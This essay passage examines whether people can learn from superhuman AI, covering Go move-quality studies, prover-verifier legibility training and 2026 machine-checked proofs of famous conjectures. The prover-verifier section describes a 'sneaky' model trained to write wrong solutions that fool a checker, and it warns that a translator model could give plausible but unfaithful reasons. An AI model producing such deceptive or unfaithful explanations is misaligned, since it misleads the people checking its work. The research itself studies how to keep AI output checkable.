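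Go provides far more data, but no list of the ideas players learned. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs became publicly available the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

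They used KataGo to judge each move. It chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the human move was

$$100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human move})$$

with both rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gave a 56% chance of winning and the professional's gave 53%, the professional scored 97. After allowing for differences between players, the team found little improvement from 1950 to 2016 and then a clear rise.

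*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites work on Go by Choi and colleagues, who estimated that players gained over half a percentage point per move within a year of the release of a free program in early 2017. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and it was larger for younger players. Two points per move is a lot in a game where each player may make a hundred moves.

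Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data, and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. This score tends to fall over time because each new game adds to the sequences already played, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

New moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the difference was about 0.1 points.

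The timing alone does not show that AI caused these changes. A separate study by Shin and colleagues, which *Computers and chess masters* describes, provides better evidence. It found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

### Understanding or imitation

The professionals may have improved by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the programs' solutions and continuing to use them.

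Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could account for the whole improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the team excluded these, the remaining moves still improved by a similar amount. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

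The increase in novelty might have come from players copying moves that programs had found by playing against themselves. To check this, the team added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the dataset and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. Any move that players had copied from such games would then no longer count as new, but the increase hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show that the players understood why their moves were good. A player might have memorised a program's second choice, or picked up a habit that works in many positions without knowing why. KataGo's evaluations are also imperfect, since it loses to weak programs that exploit its errors with rings of stones, and players who train with similar programs may learn the same mistakes.

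Go players also copied one another long before AI. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes an opening move that was popular by the early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. It vanished from professional play shortly after Go Seigen, one of the century's greatest players, criticised it in 1996. Beheim analysed more than 118,000 games played since 1600 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with the larger changes that Shin's team found, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves of each game, where players have less room to try something new.

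An experiment can more clearly separate learning a rule from copying a solution. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best routes required accepting losses at first to reach the largest rewards. People tend to avoid early losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human groups discovered the strategy. A learning program found it in under five minutes.

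In 15 other groups, the first generation had five people and three such programs. The next four generations were all human, and each participant in them chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks alone. In nine of the 15 groups, people in the last generation still used the strategy, three generations after anyone had watched a program.

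They couldn't have succeeded by memorising a route, because every network was different. Nobody passed on written advice, yet about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation wrote that it was worth accepting losses. Most of these people probably understood the strategy, in the sense of being able to state it and use it on new cases.

But this strategy can be stated in one sentence, whereas even the people who extracted AlphaZero's concepts have trouble describing them. Brinkmann and colleagues expect that people will be unable to learn some machine strategies at all. They give the example of AlphaFold, whose success has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

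### The price of answers that people can check

Language models can write out their reasoning, but whether this makes them easier for people to learn from than a chess program depends partly on how developers train them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied *legibility*, or how easily a reader can check a solution for errors.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family that was trained on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on those from the more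 heavily trained model as on those from a less heavily trained one, even though the problems were no harder. Training did not keep the text readable because the reward depended only on the answer.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the *prover*, against a *verifier*, a model whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then trained in two roles, a "helpful" one that rewarded correct solutions the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" one that rewarded incorrect solutions it accepted. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so it no longer accepted the same kinds of errors.

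In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and arrived at 75. A hurried reader is more likely to miss the later mistake, because all the arithmetic in that solution is correct.

After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded for correct answers alone. The team calls this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at roughly 60% with this training and 80% with rewards for correctness alone.

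The legibility tax might arise because Kirchner's prover had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. A mathematician can work out a proof on scrap paper and write it up neatly afterwards. The team suggested that a second model could write up the prover's solution.

Kim and Lee trained a *solver* solely for correct answers, then trained a *translator* to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and its training discouraged convincing translations of wrong answers. The solver scored 57.0% on new problems and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained by a method like Kirchner's scored 22.3%.

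This suggests that the tax is avoidable, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They also used small, old models, and note that their version of the older method may have done badly partly because it did not allow for reasoning before the proof was written.

A translated solution may not describe how the solver found the answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how somebody arrived at it, but it could matter a lot for a medical diagnosis. The translator might give a plausible medical reason for a diagnosis that the solver had based on a doctor's ink marks.

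### What the results imply about human limits

The grandmasters' gains are evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the chess study, describes AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That conclusion is too broad, because the team had selected the concepts for being teachable. The rejected candidates may have been useless, but the study doesn't show whether any were too hard for people to learn.

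Deutsch, who thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, would expect results like these. They are only weak evidence for his view, because people invented chess and Go and already have concepts for most of what happens on the board. AlphaZero's ideas seem to combine familiar concepts, such as weak pawns and sacrifices, in new ways. A machine's theory of some part of nature might require concepts that nobody has thought of.

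The grandmasters' failure to improve on five of the concepts doesn't support McGinn's view that human minds cannot grasp some truths, because they had four new puzzles for each concept and limited time to study. But the team taught the same concepts to a network and to people, so a larger and longer version of the experiment could test for such a limit in the same way as the imagined test with a machine's theory of schizophrenia.

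The evidence for a practical limit is stronger. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters still missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles, and the improvement among Go professionals levelled off within two years. But part of the remaining gap between people and programs comes from calculation. A program can examine thousands of positions before each move, so a player who understood every idea it used would still lose.

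In the prover-verifier experiments, people struggled to check solutions to children's maths problems, which shows that a machine's answer can be hard to follow for reasons unrelated to human limits. When a machine's reasoning seems incomprehensible, a reasonable first step is therefore to try to get a version written for people. That may not always work. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were less accurate and hard to read. They suspect that a checker can be too weak to verify a much stronger system's work at all, although badly chosen training settings could also explain the failure.

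## Proofs certified by machine before people understood them

A weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger system if the system writes out every logical step in a formal language. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous conjectures, and the proofs passed such checks before anyone could follow the arguments. Mathematicians have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a proof is good enough if no person can read it all.

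### The argument over the four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, but none of these can occur in it, so no map needs five colours. People could follow this plan, but the computer needed more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements, and nobody could repeat that by hand.

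The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. He thought a traditional proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Anyone who believes Appel and Haken's result relies partly on evidence that computers work, much as a chemist relies on her instruments. Tymoczko imagined Martians who can follow the early proofs of a mathematical genius called Simon. Later, Simon announces results with proofs too long to explain, and the Martians learn to write "Simon says" instead of an argument. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

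Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof only to find out whether it is correct, so the computer had changed how they check proofs, not what a proof is. This seems right as far as correctness goes. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four-colour theorem's proof that a program could check down to the rules of logic. This left little room for doubt about the theorem but didn't help people understand why four colours are enough.

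In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem and instead reflected a desire to understand the proof. He also described a mistake he made in the 1970s, when he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published them in dense papers that few people could absorb. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, although it still had plenty of open problems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought about them, and many people joined in.

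Thurston did not say exactly what understanding a proof consists of. Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2008 that it consists of several abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in a missing step, give an overview, separate the new idea from the routine work, say where the argument uses each assumption, and adapt it to other problems.

The ancient proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is not a fraction shows the difference between memorising a proof and understanding it. Suppose that $\sqrt{2} = a/b$ in lowest terms. Then $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a^2$ is even, and therefore $a$ is even. Writing $a$ as $2c$ gives $b^2 = 2c^2$, so $b$ is also even, and the fraction was not in lowest terms. A student who has only memorised these lines may not know how to adapt them to $\sqrt{3}$, while one who understands them can replace "even" with "divisible by 3". She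 can also explain why the argument fails for $\sqrt{4}$, as it must, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The number $a^2$ can be divisible by 4 when $a$ is not, as with $a = 2$. Asking what happens to the proof when 2 is replaced by 3 or 4 is close to asking Woodward's what-if questions.

### What Lean checks

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. So Hales led a project to write a *formal proof*, one that a computer can check down to the foundations of mathematics. It took about 20 years of human labour and some 500,000 lines, Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should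 know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

Anthropic used Lean, a programming language in which a proof is an object that has to fit its statement. To prove in Lean that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, somebody has to supply a recipe that turns evidence for the first fact into evidence for the second. The evidence that $n$ is even is a number $k$ for which $n = 2k$. The recipe is to replace $k$ with $k+1$, and Lean confirms that

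$$n + 2 = 2(k+1)$$

One part of Lean translates the proofs that people or machines write, including any shortcuts, into a minimal language. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks every step of the translated proof. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, published an account of one in August 2026. But programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

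A more common danger is that Lean has checked the wrong statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3,\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement and reject any proof of it. It would be worse to accidentally add a condition that no numbers meet, because the theorem would then apply to no numbers and Lean would accept a proof a few lines long.

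Checking a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who says they have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

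People can also read too much into the presence of Lean code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the prospect of a large formal library but warn that one built hastily would probably do lasting damage.

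Even a perfect check tells us nothing about the abilities on Avigad's list. Lean would accept the proof about $\sqrt{2}$ from either student.

### A fluid that blows up

For a fluid that can't be compressed, the Navier–Stokes equations used in weather simulations are

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

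where $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure (divided by the density), $\nu$ the viscosity and $\mathbf{f}$ any outside force, such as stirring. The second term lets small swirls feed on themselves. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

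On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a blowup, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same day. In their construction, an outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. Clay's rules allow such a force, but OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, which others compiled successfully.

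Mathematicians mostly believed the result but learned little from the paper. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any understanding from the paper had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival solution, called the paper terribly written. He admitted that his own paper, also produced with a lot of AI help, was rushed too, but said its introduction at least contained the key ideas.

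These complaints came in the first two weeks, so they are evidence about the paper rather than about how hard its ideas are. Gómez-Serrano expected the paper to be useful after serious rewriting.

On 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues reported that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two different proofs.

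If the proof Lean checked differs from the one in the paper, we have good reason to believe the theorem but less reason to believe the paper. A reader who gets stuck at an obscure step can't assume that the code contains a correct version of it. She may have found a gap or missed something, and she can't tell which from the certificate. People who want to understand a certified proof therefore need to know that they are reading the one Lean checked.

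On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. The paper came without a numerical data file needed for a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully check it.

### A proof approved by people who do not fully understand it

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians had never proved that its equations define a consistent theory. The Millennium Problem is to prove this and to prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part, known as existence.

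OpenAI gave the model's 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, stated the right problem. Mint, an Indian newspaper, quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the code but kept the written version private. The committee openly approved the result based on its statement and a machine check. Tymoczko's Martians did the same with Simon, but the committee could have the steps checked again by a different program.

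A dispute soon followed the approval, and checking the proof's steps could not settle it. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) objects that the prize statement explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof. Physicists approximate the theory on finer and finer grids. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but not that the limit has the properties a physical theory needs. Under the prize statement, written by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, such an argument counts only if it comes with a proof of further properties, which Woit says OpenAI has not supplied.

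Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that the programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and he believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof is long because it took a lot of work, which people could in principle have done themselves.

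### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important of the 2026 proofs concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get bigger. The number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, stays close to an estimate called $\mathrm{li}(x)$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the error in the estimate depends on the *zeta function*,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

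The inputs $s$ are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The sum works only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other inputs. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann guessed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, then for every $x$ above 2,657,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

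For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error of 130 is within the formula's limit of 550. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann expected, but there are infinitely many zeros, and one exception would make the hypothesis false.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to a larger family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of the note. In it, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for Riemann's problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. According to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann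 Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (International Business Times, 2026), some of Claude's technical advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics.

His note places the argument in a known family. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for simpler objects, called function fields, in the twentieth century. Sergei Stepanov later found an elementary way to prove part of it. He had to show that an equation does not have too many solutions, so he built a polynomial that equals zero at each solution many times over. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats. If it has $N$ of these solutions as zeros and each counts $m$ times, then

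$$mN \le d, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

Alpöge says that whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, and that Claude found a way to imitate one by chaining many copies of a construction called a theta lift. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas as building objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For instance, any whole number divisible by $2^{10}$ is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so proving that it is smaller than 1,024 would show that it is zero.

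Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, only one of which contained any comments. To read them at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take

$$\frac{17{,}000{,}000 \times 10}{8 \times 3{,}600} \approx 5{,}900 \text{ days}$$

or about 16 years without a day off. The code is roughly seven times as long as Mathlib, the library in which volunteers have spent nine years collecting formal mathematics.

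### Certified in a day

On 21 November, a joint statement certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It was the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and it went through the four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. *Is the statement right?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, so nobody had to trust one written by Alpöge or Claude.
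2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people had compiled it, and their computers had produced the same file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. All of them worked from an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

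Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, which also covered the generalised version. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

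This is stronger evidence than mathematicians usually have for a proof of any length. Human referees can miss a gap, as they did with the finite simple groups. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford publicised a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, told the press that the draft was credible and had no major gaps, but many specialists are withholding judgement, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. If the draft is right, Masullo can explain his proof but can't yet show others that it is correct, whereas Alpöge's proof has been shown to be correct but not explained.

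In a report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad also said it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, said that mathematics is about asking why things are true and that this proof gives no answer at all.

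In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize problems like this partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old ones. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes him and adds that no one can yet tell whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere, because it is long and still rough.

### How long the proof really is

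For a few days, newspapers reported that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November, Alpöge apologised and said the figure was a joke, and nobody has released a document of that length. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that he hadn't wanted to attach a sloppy write-up to the problem and couldn't produce a readable one. He added that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

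Jay (2026) later used the number in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, to estimate that a shortened version of the proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate assumes that 14.7 million lines correspond to 250,000 pages, so it has no better basis than the joke.

The code was certainly longer than it had to be. Volunteers found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, and much of it is established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. But when the volunteers deleted everything the main theorems did not use, they could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled, so somebody would have to rewrite the proof to shorten it.

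On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions they had rewritten with Claude, one for readability and the other for brevity. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the shorter one proves exactly the same theorems.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original (20 November) | about 17 million | 16 years |
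| Readable rewrite (25 November) | about 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact rewrite (25 November) | about 76,000 | 26 days |

These times allow for looking at each line but not for understanding it, and a line of the compact version probably takes longer than a line of the original. Still, within five days it would have been wrong to conclude from the 17 million lines that the proof was too long for a person to get through in a lifetime.

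The rewrite may not show that people understood the proof better. Mathematicians usually shorten a proof by finding out what makes it work, but Sernau's team had help from Claude. A system that can test each change with Lean might shorten a proof without giving people a better idea of why it holds.

### Digesting a proof

In a lecture at this year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that he thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't complete the other three on their own.

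Machine proofs are hard to understand partly because of how machines find them. A person who works on a problem for years learns from many failed approaches which steps matter. Tao calls this knowledge a "penumbra" and says that a machine's proof can pass every check without one. Readers then have to work it out themselves. Thurston's colleagues had similar trouble with his papers on foliations, but they could ask him. Tao has noted that mathematicians can also consult Alpöge, though this will help less with the parts where Claude got ahead of him.

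One report suggests that digesting a proof can make its argument much shorter to state. Among the papers OpenAI released in October was a 49-page proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker claim that the zeros, roughly speaking, keep a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Radziwiłł called OpenAI's papers on it horribly written, but a few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, he said he had managed to summarise the argument in half a page. This doesn't show that the rest of the proof was padding, since a summary for experts can leave out every step they know how to fill in. He seems to have found the overview, which was the item on Avigad's list that the original readers had most wanted.

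Nobody has done this for the Riemann proof yet. Rubinstein published a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality but reduces that inequality to 13 claims, none of which it fully proves. He has since outlined the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz also describes two much longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages from a volunteer project and another of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI wrote a large part of both, and by the end of November no independent reviewer had checked either in full.

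These documents may not solve the problem, because a machine-written explanation can be wrong about the proof, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was wrong about how it had added two numbers. Readers can compare each claim with the Lean code, but that is slow, and Hansen found that code and text can differ even when the same company releases both. Some mathematicians still find the machines useful. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI for the new ideas and the general picture of such a paper, then tries to fill in the details himself, which tests whether he can use what he has been told.

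On 29 November, Axiom announced that it had extended the method to further families of functions. Its formal proof assumes three results from the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that it states them correctly. Avigad's list of abilities includes adapting a proof to new cases, but in this case Axiom's AI system may be better at that than any mathematician.

### A limit or a delay

The short history of these proofs is mostly consistent with human understanding being delayed. Ten days after Alpöge's announcement, people had a certified version less than 0.5% as long as the original, an outline and several drafts of a full account. Grigori Perelman wrote his proof of the Poincaré conjecture for human readers and posted it in 2002 and 2003, yet specialists took until about 2006 to publish complete accounts of it. It would be strange to expect faster progress with a proof that combines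 large areas of modern number theory and began as uncommented code. Before awarding a prize, the Clay Institute requires general acceptance and at least two years of scrutiny after publication. It has not decided how its rules apply to Alpöge's proof.

But we can't yet rule out a limit, since nobody can explain the whole Riemann argument. The expositions have been getting longer as they become more complete. A new idea might shorten the proof dramatically, which the speed-up theorem allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an idea exists. Mathematicians may divide the proof among specialists, as they do with the classification of the finite simple groups.

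People may also be able to digest only so many proofs, even if they could understand any one of them. If each of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release took one specialist a month to understand, the whole set would take 60 years of work. The world has enough mathematicians to do that once, but they could not keep up if several companies released as many papers every week. They would then have to choose which results to understand and which merely to use.

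We could test whether mathematicians understand the Riemann proof by asking them where it would fail for a similar function. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros in places the Riemann hypothesis rules out for zeta. A valid proof of the hypothesis therefore can't work for their function, and somebody who understands the proof should be able to point to the step that breaks down and explain why. If a number theorist can do this in a few years without asking a machine, and can teach students to do it, understanding will only have been delayed. It would also be a good sign if people applied the new ideas to problems that no AI had already solved.

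A limit would look more like the four-colour theorem. In the 1990s, mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements from nearly 2,000 to 633, but after fifty years of trying they still need a computer to check them. People can understand each arrangement, but nobody has found a reason that covers them all. If the Riemann proof is still more than a thousand pages long in the 2070s, after people and much better machines have tried to simplify it, it will be reasonable to suspect that no short explanation exists.
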